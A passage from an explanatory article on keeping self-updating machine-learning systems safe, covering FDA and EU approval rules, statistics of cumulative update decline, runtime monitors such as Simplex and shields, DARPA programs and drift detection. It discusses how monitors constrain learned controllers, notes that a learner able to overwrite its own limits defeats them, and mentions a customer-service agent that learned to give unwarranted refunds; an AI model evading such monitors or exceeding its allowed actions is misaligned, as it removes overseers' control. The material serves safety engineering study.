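| Impact assessment | The car may mistake wet asphalt for snow and brake too early; test the surface detector separately and give drivers a warning light |

The middle row matters most. The maker sets the pass mark before it sees the results, so it can't lower the mark for an update it has already paid to develop. The regulator reviews the method once instead of reviewing every update made with it. A plan can also cover updates that the software installs automatically, so it is one of the few existing ways a self-updating system could win approval.

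Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, was an early example of software whose maker used a change control plan to cover future modifications. The software shows medical professionals who aren't ultrasound specialists how to move the probe to get usable pictures of the heart. It was a good candidate for such a plan because a cardiologist still reviews the pictures, so a poor update would be more likely to produce an unusable image than an unnoticed wrong diagnosis.

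#### Changes that nobody listed

The plan covers only changes the maker foresaw. On black ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the toy car needs a θ of about 0.51, which is outside the planned range of 0.2 to 0.3, so the maker would have to go back to the regulator. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission, and that a flowchart helps makers decide.

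A broader plan has the same problem as DARPA's fixed limits. If the plan allowed any θ from 0.07 to 0.51, it would cover black ice, but it would also allow a car to start braking 98 meters before the line on dry asphalt. The plan's tests would have to catch that, and the maker can write good tests only for conditions it has thought of.

Permitted changes can also combine in ways that nobody has tested. A plan with six independent modifications allows 64 versions of the device, and testing the original and each modification alone covers only seven of them. A maker can avoid this gap by testing the exact version it is about to release, including every earlier change, and a regulator should probably require this. The maker of a self-updating system would then be back to testing every version, but would no longer have to wait for a regulator to approve each one.

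### The EU's rule for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers systems that keep learning after sale. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring and credit decisions and safety components in products that EU law already regulates. Before selling such a system, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded it in the technical documentation.

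Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs to later operations. The toy car that brakes too early in April is in such a feedback loop. A provider who knew about the loop could schedule an occasional hard stop on an empty road to collect the missing measurement.

The EU's version resembles the FDA's, but the outside check can be weaker. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same company could then write the plan, decide that it is adequate and judge whether a later change falls within it. Market authorities could intervene only afterwards. That may be acceptable for a hiring tool, but it would be a poor model for anything that can injure people quickly. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and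 it leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws.

No provider has yet had to defend a predetermined change under these rules. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Rules | What an approval covers | What calls for a new review | Learning in use |
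|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | A frozen model | A retrained model | Outside the scope |
| FAA roadmap | One learned version | Each new version | Research topic that may need new rules |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | A weapon with its algorithms, missions, environments and targets | A version that differs substantially | No separate provision |
| FDA change control plan | The device and the listed changes | A significant change outside the plan | Possible if the plan covers it |
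| EU AI Act | The system and changes determined in advance | A substantial modification | Articles 15(4) and 43(4) |

### How approved updates add up to a decline

A plan that lets a maker approve its own updates needs a pass mark. The pass mark usually allows some loss of performance, because no finite test can show that a new version is exactly as good as the old one. The maker chooses a margin, the largest loss it will tolerate, and tests whether the true loss is smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

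Suppose a program that reads scans is right in 90 percent of cases, and each update is allowed to be up to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the version before it. If ten updates in a row each lose the full 0.5 points, accuracy falls to 85 percent, even though every update passed.

A smaller margin would help, but it requires many more labeled cases. Suppose exactly one of the two versions is right in 10 percent of cases. For a test with a 0.5-point margin and a 5 percent error rate, the maker needs about 25,000 labeled cases to have an 80 percent chance of passing an update that is just as good as its predecessor. A 2-point margin requires about 1,500, so a maker with few cases will be tempted to ask for the wider margin.

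The 5-point loss is a worst case. A sound test passes an update that is exactly 0.5 points worse only 5 percent of the time, so ten such updates are extremely unlikely to pass in a row. But with the same 25,000 cases per test, an update that is 0.2 points worse passes about 44 percent of the time. If the maker proposed one such update every week, about 23 of the 52 would pass in a year, and accuracy would fall by about 4.6 points.

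Developers usually try to make their products better, and real improvements would offset some of this loss. A steady decline is more likely when the updates have another purpose, such as making the program faster, or when the new training data are worse than the old. A self-updating system may learn from worse data because nobody selects what it trains on.

#### Choosing what to compare with

One repair is to compare every update with the original version. Each approved version is then no more than 0.5 points worse than the original, apart from errors of chance, however many updates came between. But this allows later gains to be lost. If an update raised accuracy from 90 to 94 percent, the next one could lower it to 89.5 percent and still pass. A better rule requires each update to pass a comparison with both the original and the best version that has clearly proved superior.

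US law already contains a protection of the first kind. Many medical devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legal to sell. When Congress authorized change control plans, it required that if the comparison device has changed under such a plan, makers use the version the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. This stops a decline in one product from lowering the standard for the next, but it doesn't limit the decline within a single plan.

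#### Twenty chances to be wrong

Even with a fixed comparison, every extra test is another chance of a wrong approval, as it was with the toy car's 40 versions. If a maker proposes 20 harmful updates and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing its test, the probability of approving at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

A stricter test for each update lowers that figure but also rejects more of the good updates. The table assumes that a real improvement of a certain size would pass a test at the usual 5 percent significance level 80 percent of the time, and that the amount of test data stays the same.

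| Error rate allowed per test | Chance of approving at least one of 20 harmful updates | Chance of approving the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 64% | 80% |
| 0.25 percent | 4.9% | 37% |
| Falls with each test, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent | 4.8% | 73% on the first test, 10% on the twentieth |

The second rule works only if the maker knows in advance that it will propose 20 updates. The third rule works for any number of updates because it gives test number i a share of the total proportional to 1/i². But it gets steadily harder to satisfy, and after a few years the device would effectively be locked.

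### Approval policies with an error budget

Jean Feng and colleagues looked for a better bargain in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, which deals with this kind of decline under the name bio-creep. They treated approval as an automatic rule that accepts or rejects each modification as test results come in. Two of their policies, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, come with guaranteed error rates. They draw on three statistical techniques:

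- Group-sequential testing lets the maker look at the results several times while data accumulate. Looking five times with an ordinary 5 percent test would raise the chance of a wrong approval to about 13 percent, so the method sets a stricter threshold for each look.
- Gate-keeping puts the comparisons in order. The maker tests an update against a second reference version only if it has passed against the first, and so doesn't have to split its error allowance between them.
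- Alpha-investing treats the error allowance as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each approval earns some back, so a maker with a record of good updates doesn't face ever stricter tests.

The first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in a period (BAC stands for "bad approval count"). The second limits the share of approvals that are bad and the share of new comparison standards that are bad. The share of bad standards matters because a bad standard makes it easier for later bad updates to pass.

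A limit on the ratio permits more bad approvals as the total grows. If 5 percent of approvals may be bad, the limit allows one bad update among 20 and ten among 200. This may suit software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, because good updates help patients and the doctor can catch some mistakes. Limiting the count makes more sense for a car or a weapon, where one bad version can kill someone on its first day.

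#### The price in missed improvements

In the simulations, both policies controlled bio-creep "without substantially impacting our ability to approve beneficial modifications". This is the best evidence in their favor, and it is encouraging, but it can't be a general result because the effect on approvals depends on how much test data a maker has. To restore the 80 percent chance of approval at an error rate of 0.25 percent, a maker needs a little more than twice as many cases as at 5 percent. A large hospital network could collect them in a few weeks, but a small company that studies a rare disease might need years.

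Holding back a good update also does harm. Suppose an update would raise accuracy by 2 percentage points in a program that reads 100,000 scans a year, and the approval rule delays it for six months while data accumulate. Patients would receive about 1,000 wrong readings that the update would have prevented, and a regulator who counts only bad approvals would miss them.

A system that has to keep several skills, as the L2M agents did, needs even more test cases. A careful regulator would test an update on each of ten kinds of road instead of relying on the average. If an update that changes nothing has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, and the ten tests are independent, it has only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. Raising this to 80 percent takes about 54,000 cases for each kind of road, or 540,000 in total, compared with 25,000 for a single test of the average. A rule strict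 enough to guarantee that nothing is forgotten would reject most harmless updates until the maker had collected a great deal of data.

All of these calculations also assume fresh test data for every decision. If the maker reuses one test set and learns the results, the error rates no longer hold, for the reasons Dwork and colleagues gave.

### When the data change as well

The guarantees behind aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR require that the data come from the same distribution over the whole period. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* acknowledges this limit, which is serious because systems are usually updated to keep up with a changing world. An update that beat the old version on November's roads may be worse on April's, even if the approval was correct on the evidence available in November.

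The same work proposes a policy that learns how readily to approve updates. The software keeps several strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. Suppose it starts with equal weights on three strategies: keep the old version, wait for strong evidence, and adopt updates at once. In one month their error rates are 10, 8 and 5 percent. A typical rule multiplies each weight by e^(−10 × error rate), which raises the share of immediate adoption from 33 to 43 percent and lowers the share of keeping the old version to 26 percent. If new updates start to fail, weight shifts back toward the more cautious strategies.

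The software can also abstain, for a fixed penalty. A program that reads scans would then pass the case to a radiologist, and the toy car would leave the braking to its driver. In the simulations, the policy learned to abstain when drops in performance were common and to approve good modifications quickly when the data were stable. This answers much of the objection that locking prevents adaptation, since the policy locks the model only when locking has been working better.

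Its guarantee covers the average risk of the system in use, and only if the data shift smoothly. Winter might meet that condition if snowy stops become a little more common each week. An ice storm wouldn't, because the policy learns from errors that have already happened, so its weights would still favor the strategies that did well on the previous day's roads. Even a well-designed approval rule only decides which version drives the car, so a separate onboard monitor has to keep that version from crossing the line.

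## Safety limits enforced while the system learns

A monitor that keeps the car from crossing the line doesn't need to learn, so engineers can verify it once and lock it while the learned braking rule keeps changing after every trip. The guarantee is about a limit on the car's behavior, so it also covers versions of the car that nobody has tested. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and it is close to DARPA's 2017 request for limits that a learning system cannot override.

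### A trusted part around an untrusted one

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides a control system into two parts. The primary controller is responsible for performance and can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. The safety mechanism receives the primary controller's proposed action and outputs a safe one, changing the original as little as possible.

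The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Many times a second, it goes through a cycle like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor reads the machine's state, such as its speed and position, and works out whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after that action.
3. If it could, the switch lets the action through.
4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the backup, a simple controller that engineers have already verified.
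5. The learned controller gets control back once the machine is well inside its limits.

Step 2 looks ahead because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. A car 10 meters from a wall and moving toward it at 20 meters per second hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can't stop it in time. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore distinguishes the safe region, which contains every state without a collision, from the recovery region, the smaller set of states from which the backup can always keep the machine inside the safe region. The monitor has to act at the edge of the recovery region.

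Simplex suits a learning system partly because its inventors proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *S3A* (2012) describes its later use in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. Engineers certify the monitor and the backup in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the advanced controller changes. The toy car's maker needed about 270,000 test stops to approve 40 versions in one winter, and a sound monitor would make those stops unnecessary for checking the monitored limit.

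The learner must also be unable to alter the monitor, which matters for a car that can modify its own programming. One design, System-Level Simplex, runs the monitor and the backup on a separate chip from the complex controller. *S3A* uses this separation to defend against malware, and the separation would also stop a learning algorithm from overwriting its own limits.

### A monitor that brakes at 50 meters

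Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour) toward a stationary obstacle. Its backup is to brake in a straight line. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 meters per second every second, written 5 m/s². The distance it needs is

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

which is 20 × 0.5 + 400/10, or 50 meters. If the monitor always brakes when the obstacle is 50 meters away, the car stops in time. The calculation contains a speed, a delay and a braking rate but no θ, so it holds whatever the learned controller has come to prefer. The controller could have forgotten how to brake altogether.

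A monitor that checks ten times a second can be 2 meters late, so it should brake at 52 meters instead of 50. The controller might also accelerate during the half-second before the brakes respond. At 3 m/s², that would raise the distance from 50 meters to about 57. A safety limit that holds whatever the policy has learned must allow for the worst thing the policy can do before the backup takes effect.

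The guarantee also depends on the road surface. Dry asphalt allows braking at nearly 7 m/s², so assuming 5 m/s² is cautious there but wrong on a wet or snowy road.

| Road | Available braking | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle if braking starts at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the monitor assumes | 5 m/s² | 50 m | 0 |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 77 m | 46 km/h |
| Snow | 2 m/s² | 110 m | 56 km/h |

Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. They suggest using a model that includes the uncertainty, which here means planning for the worst road the car might meet.

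Runtime assurance makes the safety guarantee independent of the learner, but the guarantee can still fail under distribution shift. On a wet road, a learning car might start braking 80 meters from an obstacle after a few bad stops, so its monitor, which brakes at 50 meters, would never have to act. If a later update erased that skill, the monitor would still brake at 50 meters, and the car would hit the obstacle at 46 kilometers per hour.

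### Keeping exploration inside the limits

A reinforcement learner has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, and some of those actions may be dangerous. Several methods limit its options before it acts. They differ in the information they require about the world.

A shield checks each action against rules that its designers wrote in advance. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) traces the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), whose shield used temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually be true. Suppose a car on a road divided into squares is three squares from a line it must not cross, moving two squares per step. At each step it can speed up by one, hold its speed or slow down by one, and then it moves. Speeding up would take it exactly to the line, which breaks no rule yet, but at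 a speed of three it would have to cross on the next step, so the shield blocks that action. The shield allows the other two because the car can still stop in time after either one, and the learner can explore freely between them.

This works as long as the model lists every possible result of each action. If the car sometimes slides one square too far on an icy square, and the model omits that possibility, the shield will approve actions that can take the car across the line.

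A control barrier function suits machines that move continuously. Engineers define a quantity that is positive while the machine is safe, and they limit how fast it may fall as it approaches zero. For the car, suppose the quantity is the distance to the line, which may shrink by at most a quarter of its current value per second. The car may then travel at up to 20 meters per second when it is 80 meters from the line, 10 at 40 meters, and 2.5 at 10 meters. If the learned controller commands 15 at 40 meters, the filter reduces it to 10, and if it commands 8, the filter changes nothing. Hobbs and colleagues describe such corrections as smooth and minimally invasive, in contrast to a backup that takes over completely.

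The rule assumes that the machine can always obey it. Slowing from 20 meters per second as the rule requires takes braking of up to 5 m/s². On snow, where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 meters to stop even without a delay. A car at full speed 80 meters from the line would therefore cross it, because the tires couldn't slow the car as quickly as the filter required.

Another group of methods learns the model itself and tracks its uncertainty. A common tool is Gaussian process regression, which gives an estimate with a range around it. Suppose that after a few stops the car estimates its braking as 5 m/s², give or take 1.5. A cautious system plans with 3.5 and starts braking at 67 meters. After many more stops the range narrows to 0.4 on either side, and the system can wait until about 53 meters.

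Such a method needs calibrated uncertainty, which means that ranges labeled "99 percent" contain the truth 99 percent of the time. Even then, the true braking would fall below the range in about one stop in 200, or once every 20 days for a car that makes ten stops a day. Calibration can also fail when conditions become dangerous. After a thousand stops on dry asphalt, a car has a narrow range, and on the first icy morning its true braking falls below that range.

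### What the L2M teams built

The reflexes and instincts in HRL's driving system override the learned policy, as a Simplex backup does, but they differ from Simplex in how they detect and respond to problems.

#### Reflexive adaptation

Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, wanted autonomous agents to be able to respond to dangers that nobody had described beforehand. Their module passes each image from the car's camera through a network that compresses and rebuilds it. They trained the network on 72,000 images from an hour of simulated driving through a town with no obstacles. The network rebuilds familiar scenes more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the difference between an image and its copy measures how unfamiliar the scene is.

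At each step the module fits a curve to the last 15 differences and extends it seven steps ahead. If at least the last three predicted values are above a threshold, the module takes control for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. It tries combinations of steering, throttle and braking, estimates which ones slow the growth of the difference, and soon settles on the best one it has found. The method assumes that a scene that is becoming more familiar is probably becoming safer.

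The researchers tested the module in the CARLA simulator with nine stationary obstacles, including parked cars, a vending machine and a garbage container. At 20 kilometers per hour the module avoided a collision in 71 percent of runs. Random actions succeeded in 24 percent, and a car that took no action hit the obstacle every time. At 30 kilometers per hour the module succeeded in 68.8 percent of runs and random actions in 25 percent, but the researchers triggered the response by hand, so these runs tested only the maneuver, not the detection. The worst result at that speed was 25 percent, for a car parked on a curved road.

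The response is much better than chance but still far from a safety limit. At 20 kilometers per hour, the car crashed in 52 of the 180 runs (20 per obstacle). On average, the module detected the obstacle about 8 meters away. With a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², a car at that speed can stop in less than 6 meters, so simply braking hard might well have prevented many of the crashes. Maguire and colleagues weren't trying to build the best obstacle avoidance, and their method, unlike a braking rule, works without information about what an obstacle is or how far away it is.

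The method treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, which can cause a problem in a system that keeps learning. Maguire and colleagues allow the image network to train on the system's past experience. After enough encounters, a car parked in the lane would look familiar and the alarm would stop, although hitting the car would be just as harmful. The policy is meant to have learned to steer around parked cars by then, but the method does not check that it has.

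#### The instinct network

The instinct network comes closer to a trusted monitor because it doesn't change while the rest of the system learns. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, paired it with an ordinary policy network. The combined system acts according to

action = m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

where the instinct network chooses m, between 0 and 1. At 1 the policy is in charge, and at 0 the instinct is. In the first version an evolutionary search shaped both networks before the agent's "lifetime" began. On a simple two-dimensional map the agent then learned to reach new targets without entering any no-go zone.

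The search took a lot of computation, so Grbic and Risi replaced it in 2021 with two stages of training. They first trained a policy to reach a goal with no hazards present. Then they froze the policy, added hazards and trained the instinct to prevent collisions. The instinct's reward included a heavy penalty for each collision and grew with m, which discouraged unnecessary interference. Finally, they froze the instinct and attached it to an untrained policy that had to learn a new task, either pressing the correct button or pushing a box to a target.

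The new policies ran into far fewer hazards than policies that learned without an instinct. On the button task, the median over ten training runs was 608 violations, or about one per hundred episodes, since each run contained about 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps. Methods designed to respect constraints averaged 25 violations per episode in the simulator's original benchmark, but the comparison is rough because Grbic and Risi had modified the task. The protected agent moved more carefully and scored slightly lower than the others on the button task, and it scored about the same on the box task.

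One violation per hundred episodes is a good result for a learner that starts with random actions, but a hard limit would have allowed none. The mixing formula is part of the reason. If the policy steers fully left around an obstacle, the instinct steers fully right, and m is 0.5, the average goes straight into the obstacle, though either action alone would have missed it. A switch that picks one action or the other doesn't have this problem.

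The simulator also gave the network help that a car wouldn't have, with separate sensors for hazards and the same kind of hazard in every task. Grbic and Risi acknowledge that the work still needs better guarantees that the instinct will transfer. Because the instinct stays frozen, engineers could in principle prove a property of its weights once and rely on that proof while the policy changes. This would make the instinct more like a Simplex backup.

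Baker and colleagues evaluated HRL's system as a whole and did not report the precise effect of each component. Their scores therefore don't show how many collisions the reflexes and instincts prevented after HRL combined them with the other nine components.

### Aviation standards and flight trials

Hobbs and colleagues note that makers of commercial aircraft have to show that safety holds for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and that nobody can show this for a large neural network by testing it. Aviation therefore has a strong reason to want a bound that doesn't depend on the learner. In 2017 ASTM International, a standards organization, published F3269, a practice for bounding complex functions in unmanned aircraft, and in 2021 it extended the practice to aircraft systems more broadly. F3269 follows the Simplex pattern, which surrounds the complex function with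 a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions that engineers develop by conventional methods. The standard gives an applicant a recognized way to organize the safety argument, but the applicant still has to show that the monitor and the recovery function work for the particular aircraft.

The best evidence that the pattern works in flight comes from a system whose primary controller is a human. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its response didn't depend on why the pilot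 had stopped flying, and it would respond the same way to a neural network that had learned to dive.

In DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, Collins Aerospace and its partners, including Stanford University, tested the idea on a learned component in a Boeing system that steers an aircraft while it taxis. They gave the component a simulated defect, and their runtime monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The team's goals included constraints on how learned components adapt in operation, but the component in this first-phase demonstration was not learning while the aircraft taxied. The published account gives no failure rates.

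In December 2022, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, under the control of machine-learning agents. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. All the learning took place on the ground between flights, so each flight tested a fixed version. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. The trials are good evidence that a team can revise a learned controller quickly and fly it safely under supervision, but weak evidence about a controller that revises itself.

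In the mid-2000s, NASA tested neural networks that learned during flight on a modified F-15 with a test pilot on board. The networks adjusted the flight controls to compensate for simulated failures, such as a jammed tail surface. This was much narrower than lifelong learning, since the networks corrected the handling of one aircraft and didn't have to keep a growing set of skills.

### Goals that have no boundary

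The methods above all need a quantity that a monitor can compute. Hobbs and colleagues write each safety requirement as a function of the machine's state that must never fall below zero. For two aircraft in formation, the function is the distance between them minus 30 meters. Many requirements don't fit this form. A monitor can keep a surveillance drone inside a permitted area, but it has no formula for checking whether the drone has identified the right vehicle.

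A monitor on the customer-service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds could block any refund above 50 dollars, whatever the agent had stored in its memory. It couldn't distinguish a deserved refund of 40 dollars from an undeserved one, because that depends on what the customer wrote. A cap limits the cost of each bad decision, and if the agent makes a thousand decisions a day, the operator also needs a cap on the daily total.

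A safety limit also can't make a system do its job. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies every rule about distance and speed. If learning ruins a car's ability to drive, a monitor may prevent crashes by triggering repeated emergency stops. This is much better for the passengers, but the car still can't take them where they need to go.

### A monitor that depends on learned perception

The monitor can apply the 50-meter rule only if it has the obstacle's location. Aircraft measure altitude with well-understood instruments, but cars often detect obstacles with a neural network that processes camera images. If that network misses a stopped truck, a monitor that is working correctly will still let the car drive on, because it has no distance to check.

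Shared faults limit the benefit of adding a second network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant learned components tend to share faults, and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead of copies. Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. If half of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog, both miss about one in 2,000.

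*Synergistic Simplex* extends the architecture to the perception stage, where the learned part and the safety part can cooperate. In a system that keeps learning, the two must be strictly separated. If the monitor used the same image network as the learned controller, every update to the controller would also change the monitor, and the assurance would again depend on the learner. The monitor needs a frozen copy of the network or, better, a sensor such as radar that involves no learning.

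### A backup that is itself unsafe

Braking alone often isn't enough as a safe default. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) simulated a car that meets an obstacle at a T-junction, with good grip and many combinations of speed and time to collision. Emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 45 percent of cases, while maneuvers that included steering avoided it in 81 percent. Including steering also reduced the average remaining impact speed from 18.9 to 9.3 kilometers per hour.

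These figures are consistent with the braking example because the monitor's guarantee holds only if it acts while the car can still stop, and many of the simulated cases began too late for that. On a real road, an obstacle can appear inside the stopping distance, as when a child runs out from between parked cars, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. A backup that steers would save more people, but it would be more complex and harder to verify because it has to know whether the next lane is empty. Simplex relies on the backup being simple. Even braking can cause an accident if another car is following closely.

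Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup's plans while the system runs instead of verifying the backup in advance. The machine always holds a spare plan that has passed the check. Before the car carries out a new action, the monitor determines whether the car would still have a checked plan afterwards. If so, the car goes ahead and stores the new plan, and if not, it carries out the plan it already has. The backup can therefore be complicated or even learned, since a bad plan fails the check and the car keeps its old one.

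Mehmood and colleagues proved that the architecture is safe. In one of their case studies, it prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s even though the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe commands. The architecture would suit a system whose backup also learns, but it still requires an accurate model of how the machine moves, because the check predicts where each plan leads. For example, a plan that assumes 5 m/s² of braking will pass the check on a road too wet to allow it, and then fail.

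### Limits that leave too little room

A monitor that always assumes the worst road conditions keeps the guarantee, but it also slows the car on good roads. A car that can see 50 meters ahead and brake at 5 m/s² can travel at 72 kilometers per hour and still stop for anything stationary that comes into view. If the monitor assumes a wet road, the limit falls to 57 kilometers per hour, and if it assumes snow, to 47, even in summer. Owners might accept that in a delivery robot but probably not in a car, and they could be tempted to switch the monitor off.

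A strict monitor also restricts what the system can learn. The toy car that braked too early in April never detected its error because it never braked hard enough to measure the grip. A monitor that always intervenes at 110 meters would have the same effect, since the learner would never make a hard stop on dry asphalt and couldn't provide the evidence for relaxing the limit.

A loose monitor can spoil the learning in the opposite way. If the car drives fast toward obstacles and the monitor always stops it in time, the learner is rewarded for speed and never penalized for the risk. In Grbic and Risi's 2020 design, the learning algorithm updates the policy using the action the policy proposed, even when the instinct replaced it with a safer one. A dangerous proposal could then be credited with a good outcome. Designers can counter this by penalizing the learner for every intervention.

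The habit of relying on the monitor matters because no real monitor is perfect. Suppose one intervention in 10,000 fails, and a fleet has 10,000 cars. If each car needs its monitor to intervene once a month, the fleet has about one failure a month. If the cars have learned to rely on it ten times a day, the fleet has ten failures a day with the same monitor. Hobbs and colleagues stress that runtime assurance is meant to add confidence, and that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed.

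An operator can avoid slowing the car unnecessarily by adjusting the limit to the conditions. The monitor could assume braking of 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² when the rain sensor detects water. The guarantee would then depend on the rain sensor as well as the brakes, and both wear out. Someone would have to keep measuring whether the cars in service can still brake as hard as the monitor assumes.

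## Assurance renewed during operation

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which ran in roughly the same years as L2M, aimed for continual assurance. Under this approach, engineers provide provisional assurance at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate it during operation as the system and its environment change.

### An assurance case with live measurements

An assurance case is a chain of reasoning from evidence to a claim about a system. For a conventional product, engineers build the case from test results and other engineering data before fielding it. In its 2017 briefing on the program, DARPA used brakes to show where this approach stops working. Engineers could assure brakes that a driver operates electronically, but not automatic brakes that use a trained network to detect obstacles and a learning system to model how the car moves.

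The program wanted learning components to supply "conditional evidence", which in practice means evidence that counts only while certain conditions hold. Monitors check those conditions in operation, and software re-evaluates the case as their readings arrive. The toy car's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence before sale | Live measurement | Response if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
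| The car brakes at the right point on dry asphalt | Algebra, for θ between 0.0728 and 0.0777 | θ after every update | Restore the last θ inside the range |
| The brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s² | Track tests | Braking rate in every hard stop | Lower the top speed until a mechanic checks the brakes |
| The car can tell snow from dry asphalt | Tests of the surface detector | The detector's answer compared with wheel slip | Hand braking to the driver |
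| Fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails | 3,000 clean stops | Recorded overruns | Restore the tested version and investigate |

The overall claim, that the car stops safely, depends on all four supporting claims. If engineers are 99 percent confident in each, they can be at least 96 percent confident in all of them together, because the chances of error add up to at most 4 percent. Several weak stops might then lower their confidence in the brakes to 90 percent, which would lower the combined figure to 87 percent. If the maker's rules require 95 percent for normal driving, the car drives more slowly until the brakes have new pads and the figure recovers.

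The maker has to write those rules before deploying the fleet, or someone will have to decide in a hurry at each alarm whether to stop it. The percentages are harder to justify. A count of clean stops supports a confidence level, but the 99 percent for the surface detector may be an engineer's judgment, and a calculation that combines the two looks more exact than it is. DARPA treated this as a research problem and asked for a formal way to assess whether an assurance case is valid and how much confidence it deserves.

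### What Assured Autonomy planned and demonstrated

The 2017 briefing gave targets for three phases, which DARPA labeled illustrative. Monitoring would add 50 percent to a system's normal use of resources in Phase 1 and 10 percent in Phase 3. Over the same phases, the assurance cases would grow from 10 pieces of conditional evidence to 1,000. The most ambitious target was to cut physical trials a thousandfold, from the usual 10,000–100,000 to 10–100. Even 100 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from proofs, simulation and monitoring.

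Phase 1 lasted 18 months. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes its three main demonstrations:

| Platform | Teams | Design | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Boeing test aircraft, and a simulator, for taxiing | Collins Aerospace, University of California, Berkeley, SGT | Monitors detect obstacles and bad camera images, then choose a safe response | The aircraft steered around an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured the camera |
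| Polaris MRZR, a military ground vehicle | HRL Laboratories, an Army vehicle center | A verified program sorts laser-scanner points into ground and not-ground, and a monitor measures departures from a mathematical model | The vehicle could identify obstacles on a planned path |
| Undersea vehicle | Vanderbilt University, University of Pennsylvania, Northrop Grumman | A learned component assesses conditions and plans other courses of action | The vehicle inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map, using less time and energy |

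The Boeing test is the clearest example of rules that depend on which assumption has failed. When the aircraft met an obstacle, its camera still worked, so it could go around. When the camera was blocked, the aircraft could not choose a safe path, so it stopped. Before the vehicle test, HRL's team used its tools to compute the circumstances in which a neural network could behave unsafely, then reproduced them in simulation to confirm the danger. A monitor could then watch for those circumstances during operation.

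DARPA reported significant improvements but no detection rates, false-alarm rates or numbers of trials, so nobody can compare the demonstrations with the 2017 targets. It also described no component that learned during operation. The undersea vehicle changed its plan as conditions changed, which a fixed model can do. The demonstrations are therefore evidence that monitors can protect a machine with trained components, but they do not show whether an assurance case can be kept valid while a component is still changing.

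The supporting research had a similar emphasis. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* gives SRI's funding as $2.02 million and lists the aims of the TrinityAI tools SRI developed as trustworthy teamwork between people and AI, resistance to attack, and decisions that people can interpret. None of these aims is specific to a system that learns in use. Sandeep Neema, who managed the program, said the technologies still needed important work before they would be eligible for real-world deployment, including making them more robust to changes in the environment.

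### How long a change goes unnoticed

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's performance, or in its inputs, after fielding. Suppose the toy car's failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent. One bad stop shows nothing, since the car had occasional failures before. A monitor has to accumulate evidence, and a standard way to do this is a running score called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

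1. The score starts at 0.
2. Each failed stop adds 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, because a failure is three times as likely at the new rate as at the old one.
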